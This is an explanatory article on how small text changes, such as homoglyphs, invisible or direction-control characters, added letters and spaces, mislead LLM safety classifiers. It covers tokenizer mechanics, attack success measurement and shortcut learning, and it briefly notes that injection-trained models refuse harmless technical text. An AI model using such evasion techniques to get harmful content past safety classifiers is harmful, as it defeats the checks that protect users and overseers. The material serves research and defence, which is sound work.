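# Character injection and other small text changes that mislead language-model safety classifiers

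## What is a safety classifier, and what counts as a perturbation attack?

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels text as allowed or disallowed before a system acts on it or shows it to anyone. Companies use these classifiers with large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to block harmful requests and harmful replies. A perturbation is a small change to a text, sometimes one swapped word or one invisible character, that can lead a classifier to pass what it would otherwise have flagged, while the intended reader can still recover the meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early demonstrations of such attacks, against spam filters, to 2004.

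An input classifier reads what a user has typed, or a document the application has fetched, before the language model receives it. An output classifier reads the model's reply before the user does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used one of each, and its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) explains that an input filter passes unflagged text to the language model unchanged, but blocks flagged text and triggers a refusal.

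The developer of an application or the provider of the language model can run the filter. It is often a small model, to limit the delay it adds to every message. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine classifiers with 22 million to 596 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the language models in the same study, has eight billion.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

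A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Write p(x) for the probability, according to the classifier, that the text x is disallowed. He and colleagues use the rule

f(x) = 1 if p(x) > 0.5, and f(x) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that the classifier flags the text and 0 that it passes it. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags; a false negative is a disallowed text that it passes. Nothing obliges anyone to choose 0.5, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) contains a stark case. Sixty attack prompts of one type had a mean score of 0.05, so the classifier caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03.

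A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, which vastly outnumber attacks. The detector that Jacob and colleagues built caught 65.3 percent of the attacks in their benchmark while flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless texts. Suppose that a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with those rates would stop 653 attacks and 999 harmless messages. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would stop 9,990 harmless messages. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the threshold high, but a perturbation then doesn't have to lower a text's score as much to get it through. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a compromise that sets two thresholds and sends the texts that score between them to a slower and more expensive model.

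### What the classifier looks for

Some safety classifiers screen for hate speech or violence, but many of those studied in perturbation research look for two kinds of attack on the language model itself. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get round the restrictions on what a model may produce. A prompt injection is text that exploits how an application combines its own instructions with outside material. In a harmless example from Jacob and colleagues, an application asks a model to summarise the Declaration of Independence, but someone has added a line to the document telling the model to print a single word instead, and the model prints the word. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in practice, and some detectors do not distinguish between them.

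A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and where it splits depends on the exact characters. The classifier receives each token as a number. Training adjusts the classifier so that certain patterns in its input raise or lower the score. These patterns are called learned features, and they can be unreliable. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave a widely used detector a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The word "ignore" is common in prompt injections, and the detector flagged the question as an attack.

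### Three conditions and two readers

A perturbation attack on a safety classifier succeeds when three conditions hold:

1. The classifier flags the original text.
2. The changed text is close to the original by some stated measure, such as the number of characters or words that differ.
3. The classifier passes the changed text, and the intended reader still recovers the original meaning.

The first condition excludes text that would have got through anyway. The second excludes a new text on the same subject. The third involves two readers, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary misclassification.

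A perturbation attack must change a text in a way that misleads the classifier but still lets the intended recipient interpret it. Anyone can defeat a classifier by scrambling a message completely, but then the message is useless. The recipient may be a person, as when the classifier screens a chatbot's output. When the classifier screens input, the recipient is normally the language model, which has had different training and often has a different tokenizer. The attacker's options depend on how differently the classifier and the recipient process text, so one cannot judge a classifier's robustness by examining the classifier alone.

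The two main forms of text perturbation are character injection and word substitution. Character injection adds, replaces or rearranges characters. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a dozen varieties on the word "Hello", which becomes "H3110" when digits replace letters. Other varieties use invisible characters or homoglyphs, which look like other characters but have different codes. Word substitution replaces a word with one of similar meaning. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a model that sorts film reviews rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 percent confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the model rated the sentence negative with 100 percent confidence, though a person would read both versions as praise.

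The risks to the attacker also differ. Character injection may make the original words hard to read, while word substitution keeps the text legible but may change its meaning.

That second risk has distorted a good deal of research. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same group, examined two leading methods of word substitution. One had changed a review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model changed its classification of the review, but a human reader might have done the same. People rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale where 4 meant "agree", and the two methods averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The researchers then tightened one of the methods until people agreed that it preserved meaning and it introduced no grammatical errors. Its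 success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points across five datasets, from over 80 percent to under 20, which shows that most of the apparent successes had failed the third condition.

That reassuring result does not transfer directly to safety classifiers. Morris and colleagues list four constraints that a perturbation may have to meet: it should keep the meaning, keep the grammar, stay close to the original spelling, and arouse no suspicion in a human reader. Which constraints matter depends on the setting. In their example, people reading a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't care as long as they can read it. A language model behind an input filter is similar because it can often act on text that a person would find clumsy or obviously altered. When it can, the perturbation only has to keep the meaning.

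It is also harder to test whether a changed text keeps its meaning when the reader is a language model. Researchers usually ask people to label the changed text and check whether their label matches the original, as in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). For an input filter, the more direct test is whether the language model still carries out the original request when given the changed text.

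### What the attacker can see

An attacker who uses a public service may learn only the label, "blocked" or "not blocked". Some services also return the score. When a developer publishes a classifier for download, anyone can inspect its parameters, also called weights, and calculate how each part of a text affects the score.

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores has a large advantage over one who sees only its labels. If a change lowers a score from 0.97 to 0.81 against a threshold of 0.5, the scores show that the change helped and is worth building on, while the label shows only that the text is still blocked. Label-only attacks do work, but they take more trial and error. Across machine learning generally, NIST reports that recent attacks without inside knowledge typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so limiting queries gives some protection but not strong protection. An attacker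 can also develop a perturbation on an open classifier and try it on a closed one.

Sources define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system and allows "black-box" attackers to see scores. Hackett and colleagues call a target white-box if it reveals scores and black-box if it gives only a label. The attackers in two papers that both report black-box results may therefore have had quite different access to the target.

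### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of disallowed test texts that a classifier passes after perturbation. Studies differ on which texts they count. The figures below are invented for two classifiers tested on the same 200 disallowed texts. In this example, any text that a classifier passed before perturbation still passes afterward.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
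|---|---|---|
| Flagged before any change | 120 | 198 |
| Missed before any change | 80 | 2 |
| Flagged at first, passed after perturbation | 60 | 99 |
| Passed after perturbation, in total | 140 | 101 |
| Success rate among texts flagged at first | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate among all 200 texts | 70% | 50.5% |

Perturbation makes both classifiers miss half of the texts they had flagged, so they are equally fragile. But A looks much worse when all the texts are counted. In general, if a classifier misses a share m of the unchanged texts and perturbation makes it miss a share s of the rest, its miss rate over all texts is m + (1 − m)s. For A, m is 0.4 and s is 0.5, so the rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

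Real baselines can be as poor as A's. Hackett and colleagues define success as the rate at which a classifier labels modified attacks as benign, which appears to include attacks it had already missed before modification. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged only 58.92 percent of their unmodified prompt injections, so a perturbation that changed nothing would have scored about 41 percent against it over all the texts. In their tests with language models, He and colleagues kept only prompts that the classifier had initially flagged, which fits the first condition above. The success rate over all texts is still useful to an operator who may want to know how much gets through in total, but without the baseline, readers can't tell whether the perturbations fooled the classifier or it was already missing many attacks.

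The number of attempts also affects the success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one got a single try per prompt and the other got 392. A method that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. A test that tries a dozen perturbations on each text, and counts the text if any of them gets through, inflates its success rate in a similar way. Occasionally "success" refers to the opposite error. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), it means that a classifier flags a harmless image after perturbation.

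Even a carefully measured success rate only counts the texts that get past the classifier, and those texts may not cause harm. The test text may have been innocuous to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The perturbation may also have garbled the request, the language model may understand it and refuse, or an output classifier may catch the reply. A study by He and colleagues tracked how language models responded to prompts that had passed the classifier. When the prompts were lengthened with neutral padding, all 92 got through, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini acted on only 28 of them and Llama 3.1 8B on six. Repeating the prompt fooled the classifier in only 71 cases, but it was the more dangerous method because GPT-4.1 mini acted on 41 prompts and Llama 3.1 8B on 33.

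Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured the same gap in a simulated household where a language model directs a robot. They tested jailbreaks in general, not only small perturbations. With no filter, only 47.74 percent of the unsafe instructions led to the hazard the attacker wanted. When Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision screened the text of each instruction, 40.00 percent passed and 20.10 percent led to the hazard. When RoboGuard checked the robot's plans instead, 82.05 percent passed and 23.85 percent led to the hazard.

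## How can one changed character alter what a classifier reads?

A safety classifier receives numbers that software computes from the text's stored character codes, not from the shapes a person sees on a screen. Two texts can therefore look identical to a person and still give a classifier quite different input.

### From shapes to numbers

Each character has a code point, the number that identifies it in Unicode, a standard that covers most of the world's scripts. The character's shape on a screen is called a glyph. A font supplies the glyphs and may draw two different characters the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) gives the example of the Latin letter x (U+0078) and a Cyrillic letter that looks just like it (U+0445). To store or send text, software turns each code point into bytes. The most common scheme, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per code point.

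The tokenizer works from these codes, not the glyphs. It usually cleans the text first, for example by changing capitals to lower case, and then cuts it into words. It splits each word into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the classifier uses to look up a vector, or embedding, whose values were set during training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. The classifier's later layers combine the vectors to produce the score.

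The table shows the word "lottery", which is common in spam, at each of these steps, first in ordinary letters and then with a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one. The tokens are invented but plausible, since real tokenizers differ.

| Step | Latin o | Cyrillic o |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | lottery | lottery |
| Code point of the second letter | U+006F | U+043E |
| Length in UTF-8 | 7 bytes | 8 bytes |
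| Tokens | lottery | l + (Cyrillic o) + ttery |
| Input to the classifier | one vector, familiar from spam | three vectors, none of them typical of spam |

The original character and its lookalike have different code points, and nothing later in the process records that they look alike. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) pointed out that language systems treated characters as separate symbols or gave each one a random vector at the start of training, so visual similarity had no effect. In the paper's experiments, replacing letters with similar-looking characters substantially reduced the performance of leading models but affected human readers mildly or not at all.

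### What each kind of change does to the tokens

Some characters have no glyph because they exist to control layout. The zero-width non-joiner, for instance, is used in Persian prefixes, suffixes and compound words, but does nothing useful in most other languages. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) includes a string that looks like "123" but contains 100 characters, 97 of them invisible. An invisible character may add a token when it falls between two words, and can also break a word into pieces when it falls inside one.

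The damage depends on how the tokenizer handles a character or word that is not in its vocabulary. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, compared ways of handling these on small classifiers they had trained to sort tweets into positive and negative. If "I hate this album" has an invisible character inside "hate", a tokenizer whose vocabulary consists of whole words no longer recognises that word. It either replaces the word with a placeholder for unknown items or drops it, and the classifier loses the one word that made the sentence negative. When Pajola and Conti put one invisible character into each negative word of about 75,000 negative tweets, the share that their word-based neural networks labelled positive rose from between 6 and 7 percent to more than 37 percent. Another network, which read one character at a time and ignored characters outside its vocabulary, was unaffected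 because ignoring the invisible character restored the original spelling.

Dropping strange characters does not undo a homoglyph, a lookalike character that replaces a letter, because the word is still missing that letter. If the tokenizer's vocabulary includes a token containing the homoglyph, the classifier gets a vector that training has rarely adjusted. Boucher and colleagues reported that Google Translate in 2021 translated "paypal" correctly from English into Russian, but returned the Russian word for "father" when a Cyrillic letter replaced one Latin a. Homoglyphs can also come from the same alphabet. In July 2000, scammers collected passwords through a copy of PayPal's web address that had a capital I in place of the final lower-case l.

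The language model behind an input filter must also handle the same substitutions. Popular chatbots can often, but not always, identify the letter or digit a homoglyph stands for. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found a look-alike for the digit 7 that people could read easily but most of the chatbots could not identify.

Unicode can store an accented letter such as é as a single character or as a plain e followed by a combining mark, a code point that the font draws on top of the preceding letter. The two forms look the same, but they can produce different tokens unless the tokenizer first converts one into the other. An attacker can also add a mark where none belongs, as in "democrāts", an example in *CRYPTEXT* (2023). A reader notices the mark but still recognises the word. A tokenizer that keeps accents treats ā and a as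 different characters, so the usual token for the word no longer matches.

Direction controls are invisible Unicode characters that change the order in which text is displayed. They let software mix right-to-left scripts, such as Hebrew and Arabic, with left-to-right ones. One of them makes the characters after it appear in reverse. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation program outputs 4321. The tokenizer processes characters in their stored order, so a passage stored in reverse can lose all its usual tokens. Backspace characters have a similar effect, because they remove letters from the display but leave them in the stored text.

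An added space is the crudest change and the easiest to see. It introduces no strange characters, so it creates no unknown tokens. But most tokenizers split text at spaces first, so once "airport" becomes "air port", no later step can rejoin the two parts.

An attacker can use a character change only if it reaches the classifier intact. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* by sending ten messages of each type from a Samsung phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but the sender's messaging app corrupted direction controls while the message was being composed. Backspaces are also hard to deliver because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker normally has to submit the raw characters directly.

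### The first broad tests

Engineers who built spam filters had known some of these tricks for years. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues showed how widely the tricks worked on the language systems of the time. They tested invisible characters, homoglyphs, direction controls and backspaces on five open and three commercial systems, with tasks that included translation, recognising names and detecting toxic comments. An automated search, with access only to each system's output, could make up to five changes to a text. One change was often enough to reduce performance significantly, and three could make most of the systems useless.

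Two of the eight systems were toxicity detectors, the closest in the study to modern safety classifiers. On 250 toxic sentences, homoglyphs, direction controls and backspaces reduced the performance of IBM's detector by up to 75 percent. The toxicity score for one mild insult, "You are a coward and a fool", fell from 96.8 percent to 8.2 percent with no visible change to the text.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector or on two other models in the study, one that recognised names and one that classified emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggested that the training data had contained such characters or that the tokenizers ignored them. The second explanation fits what Pajola and Conti found with their character-by-character network. It also means that a classifier that resists one kind of character injection may still be vulnerable to others.

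The study found an exception to the general rule that seeing a model's scores helps an attacker a lot. In one experiment, the researchers tried to force a model to give a chosen answer about how two sentences were related. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80.0 percent of cases when they could see the model's scores, and in up to 79.6 percent when they could see only its answers. Both figures overstate the attack's success, because the chosen answer was correct a third of the time. Still, seeing the scores helped little once the attacker could make several changes and unlimited queries.

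Pajola and Conti got more mixed results from commercial services. Their invisible characters affected 11 of the 12 tested, eight of them strongly, but had a fairly small effect on the two that detected abuse. Inserting one invisible character in each negative word lowered the median score for hateful tweets from 0.95 to 0.84 on Google's Perspective and from 0.99 to 0.97 on Microsoft's moderation tool. At a threshold of 0.5, both services would still have flagged the typical tweet.

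These results are dated, because the systems were smaller than today's language models and several of the companies have had years to respond. Boucher and colleagues also proposed defences, including one that turns the text into an image and reads the text back from it.

### Three ways of splitting a word

A perturbation can also succeed without an unusual character, because an ordinary letter in the wrong place can change the tokens. How much they change depends on how the tokenizer splits words, and three methods are common.

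A byte-pair encoding tokenizer starts training with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times and keeps each join as a rule. To split a new word, it breaks the word into characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, part of a course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives a small example in which the first rule joins u and g, so "bug" becomes b + ug.

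The order of the rules can decide whether a word survives a stray letter. Suppose that a tokenizer has learned these seven rules, invented for the purpose, in this order:

1. e + r
2. s + l
3. l + o
4. lo + t
5. t + er
6. lot + ter
7. lotter + y

The rules merge the letters of "lottery" into one token. When an s is added to the front to make "slottery", the second rule joins the s to the l, which leaves no l for the third rule to join to the o. The result is sl + o + t + ter + y. If the tokenizer had learned the rule for s + l last, "lottery" would have formed first, and the result would have been s + lottery.

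Some byte-pair tokenizers, including those of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa, build tokens from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters. They can represent any character as bytes, so they turn a homoglyph into one or more unfamiliar tokens instead of a placeholder for an unknown character.

WordPiece, which Google developed for its language model BERT, keeps a vocabulary but no rules for joining smaller pieces into tokens. According to Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, it finds the longest token that matches the beginning of a word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the rest. If "lottery" is in the vocabulary, the unchanged word is one token. With "slottery", the longest match at the beginning may be "slot", which leaves "tery" to be split into "ter" and "y". The classifier then receives two fragments and the token "slot", which it may associate with machines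 or schedules. Adding the s at the end would normally do less harm, because the tokenizer would match "lottery" first and leave the s as a separate token.

If WordPiece cannot match some part of a word, it replaces the entire word with the placeholder, while ordinary byte-pair encoding replaces only the unknown character.

The third method, Unigram, considers all the ways of splitting a word and picks the most probable. Each token has a probability that reflects how common it was in the training text, and the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* explains. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.01 for s, 0.001 for lottery, 0.001 for slot, 0.002 for ter and 0.01 for y. Then the two candidates for "slottery" are:

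s + lottery: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

slot + ter + y: 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00000002

The first split is 500 times as probable, so the key word remains a token. Unigram tends to favour splits with few tokens, because each extra token multiplies the split's probability by another small number.

If "lottery" had been very rare in the training text, with a probability of 0.000001, s + lottery would score 0.00000001, half as much as slot + ter + y, so the tokenizer would choose slot + ter + y. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens whenever the probability of "lottery" is below 0.000002. Unigram is therefore better at keeping common words intact than rare ones, and some of the words that matter most to a safety classifier, such as slang or technical names, may be rare.

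### One extra letter in practice

In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) tested what happens when an attacker puts a single letter in front of some of the words in a text. They used nine open classifiers, three each for detecting prompt injection, spam and toxic comments. For each task, one classifier used byte-pair encoding, one WordPiece and one Unigram. Each classifier received 1,000 texts that it was meant to flag. The success rates below count only the texts that the classifier flagged before the change, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

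| Task | Tokenizer | Flagged before, of 1,000 | Success rate of the attack | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Byte-pair | 622 | 2.09% | 609 |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 588 | 11.90% | 518 |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 356 | 0% | 356 |
| Spam | Byte-pair | 981 | 4.28% | 939 |
| Spam | WordPiece | 992 | 78.93% | 209 |
| Spam | Unigram | 998 | 0% | 998 |
| Toxic comments | Byte-pair | 784 | 25.26% | 586 |
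| Toxic comments | WordPiece | 785 | 76.05% | 188 |
| Toxic comments | Unigram | 877 | 0% | 877 |

The attack never succeeded against a Unigram classifier, and it succeeded most often against WordPiece classifiers on every task. An example in the paper shows why. When "idiot" became "hidiot", the byte-pair and WordPiece tokenizers split it into hid + iot, while the Unigram tokenizer kept "idiot" whole by splitting it into h + idiot. Only the Unigram classifier still labelled the sentence, which contained one other altered insult, as toxic.

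But resistance to this attack is a poor guide to choosing a classifier. The Unigram prompt-injection detector still caught all 356 prompts it had caught before the attack. The byte-pair detector missed 13 that it had caught before, but it still caught 609.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the difference is due to the tokenizer. Schulz and colleagues tested one classifier for each combination of task and tokenizer. All the byte-pair classifiers were RoBERTa models, the WordPiece ones were BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones were DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. These model families also differ in design and training. The success rate against the WordPiece classifiers ranged from 11.90 to 78.93 percent, which suggests that something other than the tokenizer matters a great deal.

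There is some evidence that the tokenizer matters too. When Schulz and colleagues split the text with a Unigram tokenizer before passing it to a WordPiece or byte-pair classifier, the attack succeeded less often. Salman and colleagues cite earlier research in which whether a text that fooled one model also fooled another depended more on the method of tokenization than on the models' design or size.

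*TokSuite* (2025) compared general language models that differed only in their tokenizers, testing them on typing errors, odd spacing, homoglyphs and other changes in several languages. The model with ByT5's tokenizer, which splits text almost byte by byte and has a vocabulary of only 259 tokens, was among the most robust, and was more robust across languages than nine of the other models. These models were not safety classifiers, but the result supports the idea that a tokenizer by itself can make a model more or less fragile.

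### Why Unigram is no guarantee

Adding a letter to the front of a word is harder for WordPiece to handle than for Unigram, because WordPiece starts matching from that end. Other changes can cause Unigram to break up words too. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) examined Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small prompt-injection detector from the DeBERTa family that uses a Unigram tokenizer.

This tokenizer removes all spaces before it splits the text, which makes an added space harmless but also removes the boundaries between words. Chester found that even in an unaltered prompt, the words "and refuse" became the tokens "andre" and "fuse". The most probable split of a whole passage can attach letters from one word to its neighbour, so the words around a key word can affect whether it remains a token.

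Chester found several altered prompts that the detector rated as safe, some with 99 percent confidence. The language model Qwen, which uses byte-pair encoding and keeps words separate, could still follow at least some of them. Chester worked by hand on a few examples and did not measure a success rate. Schulz and colleagues object that the target model often cannot fully understand such texts, and Chester says he has no formula for making prompts that it always understands. His examples still show that a Unigram tokenizer does not make a classifier immune.

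### Token segmentation bias

A classifier can recognise a word that is split into several tokens. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025) notes that a tokenizer might normally split "dangerous" into dan + ger + ous. A classifier can learn what those three tokens mean together because they appear in that order many times in its training data. A perturbation causes trouble when it produces a split that was rare or absent in that data.

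The usual way to split a text into tokens is called its canonical tokenization. An altered text can have a very different canonical tokenization from the original. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that byte-pair tokenizers split disguised text into many more tokens, and shorter ones, than ordinary text. The new pieces have different vectors from the original token, which changes how the model interprets the text. Wei and colleagues call this error token segmentation bias. Some developers try to reduce the problem by training models on varied splits of the same words.

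Wei and colleagues took 402 offensive phrases, most of them two or three words long, and put a space in the middle of each word. They gave the original and spaced versions to four open language models that act as safety classifiers: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, ShieldLM and WildGuard. Adding the spaces reduced the share of phrases that the models labelled unsafe by an average of 12 percent.

That is far less than the 78.93 percent in the worst case for TokenBreak, but the two figures measure different things. Wei and colleagues made the same change to every phrase, whether or not it helped, while Schulz and colleagues used an automated process to look for a change that worked on each text. The classifiers also differed. Wei and colleagues argue that modern models of this kind rely on context more than on individual tokens, which should make them harder to fool by splitting words. But their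 phrases had very little context, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a split would affect a whole message.

To see whether the vectors were responsible, the researchers measured how far each split had moved them. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and lower values mean their directions differ more. Llama Guard tended to give a lower probability that the text was unsafe when the split version was less similar to the original. This correlation is consistent with altered vectors causing the errors, but does not prove that they do. The similarity scores also came from a separate, smaller model, so they only indirectly measure what happened inside Llama Guard.

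## Why do classifiers rely on a few surface features, and how do we know?

Breaking up a token changes a classifier's decision only if the decision depended on that token. Many safety classifiers do depend on individual tokens, because in training they learn to associate a label with a few words or other surface features. This is called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. For example, the word "ignore" may be common in prompt injections, but it also appears in harmless text.

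### A classifier with two words

A toy classifier, invented for the purpose, shows the consequences. It starts every text at −2, adds 4 if it recognises "ignore" and adds 1 if it recognises "instructions". The logistic function turns the total s into a probability that the text is an attack:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

| Text | Total | Probability | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the instructions above" | −2 + 4 + 1 = 3 | 0.95 | Flagged |
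| The same text, with "ignore" no longer recognised | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.27 | Passed |
| "Can I ignore this warning?" | −2 + 4 = 2 | 0.88 | Flagged |
| "Where are the instructions?" | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.27 | Passed |

The weight of 4 causes the classifier both to miss the altered attack and to wrongly flag the programmer's question. In a classifier of this kind, adding 4 to the total multiplies the odds of an attack by e⁴, or about 55, while the word "instructions" multiplies them by less than 3. A lower threshold would not help much, because the altered attack gets the same score as "Where are the instructions?".

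Suppose instead that the classifier used five features, each with a weight of 1. An attack with all five would still score 0.95. Hiding one would lower the score only to 0.88, and the attacker would have to hide three to get past the classifier. A harmless text with one of the features would score 0.27.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, make the same argument about language models given extra training to resist prompt injection. They say these models rely on keywords, so they miss attacks that lack the keywords and refuse harmless technical text that contains them. However, their figures are hard to use because they defined some types of test text by outcome, such as attacks that the original model refused and the specially trained model carried out. A test set built that way will make the extra training look harmful whatever its average effect.

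### How training produces a large weight

During training, the classifier processes labelled texts one after another or in batches, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a classifier like the toy, each text changes each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight + η(y − p)x

Here y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text, p is the classifier's current probability that the text is an attack, x is 1 if the text contains the feature and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. The rule gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, whatever the reason.

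In a training set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, "ignore" might occur in 900 of the attacks and 100 of the harmless texts. The attacks would then raise the classifier's weight for the word much more often than the harmless texts would lower it. "Instructions" also occurs in recipes and manuals, so the increases and decreases in its weight would largely cancel out.

A large weight on one feature also slows the learning of others. When the classifier gives an attack a probability of 0.5, the error y − p is 0.5. Once "ignore" has raised the probability to 0.95, the error is 0.05, and every other feature in that text gets a correction only a tenth as large. The classifier must then learn subtler features mainly from the 100 attacks that lack the word.

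Intent is a subtle feature in this sense. Detecting a single word is simpler than recognising intent, which requires a network to combine many words and work out, for instance, whether a command comes from the user or from a document that the user wants summarised. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies this idea to the safety training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It offers the intuition, without proof, that these models first learn to use formatting and words like "exploit", which reduces the measured error so much that they get little further training signal to learn about harmful intent.

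### What the training data contain

A classifier will learn a shortcut only if the data contain one. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for shortcuts in WildGuard's training data. For each word w and label y, they calculated

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

This quantity, local mutual information, is large when a word is common under a label and also makes that label more likely. The five items most associated with the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Most safe prompts were questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands beginning with words like "Write" or "Create". The 100 words most associated with harm made up 34.4 percent of the average harmful prompt and 16.5 percent of the average safe one.

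The researchers then combined random words from the harm-associated list into meaningless prompts, such as "controversial target from against". WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of listed words rose, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. Words associated with safe prompts made both classifiers pass more harmful prompts, though the effect was much smaller in WildGuard. A string of alarming words has no obviously correct label, so the experiment with meaningless prompts is better evidence that the classifiers are sensitive to words than that they make errors.

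A surface feature can be a position in the prompt as well as a word. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two unrelated multiple-choice questions into one prompt. The language model Mistral failed to give a usable answer to 2.7 percent of the first questions and 2.3 percent of the second. After training with StruQ, a method for resisting prompt injection, it failed on 2.4 percent of the first and 62.2 percent of the second. In the data used for such training, the injected command usually comes late in the prompt, so position predicts the label.

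Classifiers can even use a text's origin as a shortcut. Developers often build a training set by combining collections of attacks with separate collections of harmless text, each with its own style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 such collections to train probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Fomin then left out one collection at a time to see which learned features remained useful. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features depended on particular collections. Another classifier identified which collection a text came from with 96.6 percent accuracy.

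Reliance on surface features helps explain why a detector can do very well in its developer's tests and poorly elsewhere. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) notes that the developers of three open detectors report near-perfect accuracy on their own evaluation sets. If the test texts come from the same collections as the training texts, they contain the same shortcuts, and a classifier that relies on those shortcuts will get the answers right.

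### Do surface features carry more information than intent?

Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason for shortcut learning. They write φ(x) for a surface feature of the text x, such as a word or a position, and z for the label. A classifier can minimise its training error without considering intent, they argue, when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition holds when surface features reveal far more about the label than intent does.

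If intent fixes the label, this cannot be true. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label, H(z), minus the uncertainty that remains once the feature is known:

I(φ; z) = H(z) − H(z | φ)

With equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, H(z) is 1 bit. When intent fixes the label, knowing the intent removes all uncertainty about the label, so intent carries 1 bit, the most any feature can. In the imaginary training set above, "ignore" carries about 0.53 bits. A word that occurred in every attack and in no harmless text would carry 1 bit, the same as intent.

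The inequality could hold if many labels were wrong. Suppose careless labelling had given a fifth of the texts, split evenly between the two classes, a label that contradicted their intent. Intent would then provide only 0.28 bits of information about the label, and a word that had influenced the labelling might provide more. But Li and colleagues do not estimate either quantity or present evidence of mislabelling on that scale.

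In their appendix, they give a sounder version of the argument, which is that training favours signals that are easy to detect and consistently predictive, and that a classifier is not penalised for flagging harmless texts that resemble attacks because the data lack such texts. Mutual information ignores how hard a feature is to compute, which is the difference that matters here. A classifier can rely on surface features even if they carry no more information than intent, as long as they carry enough to reduce the error and are easier to learn. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adopts a remedy that this version suggests, training on pairs of texts that share vocabulary but differ in intent.

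### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a related theory for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that small perturbations fool classifiers because the classifiers have learned patterns that do predict the label but can be destroyed by a tiny change. Li and Zhao cite this work to support their own explanation.

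The theory distinguishes useful features from robustly useful ones. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the label, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for input x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input.

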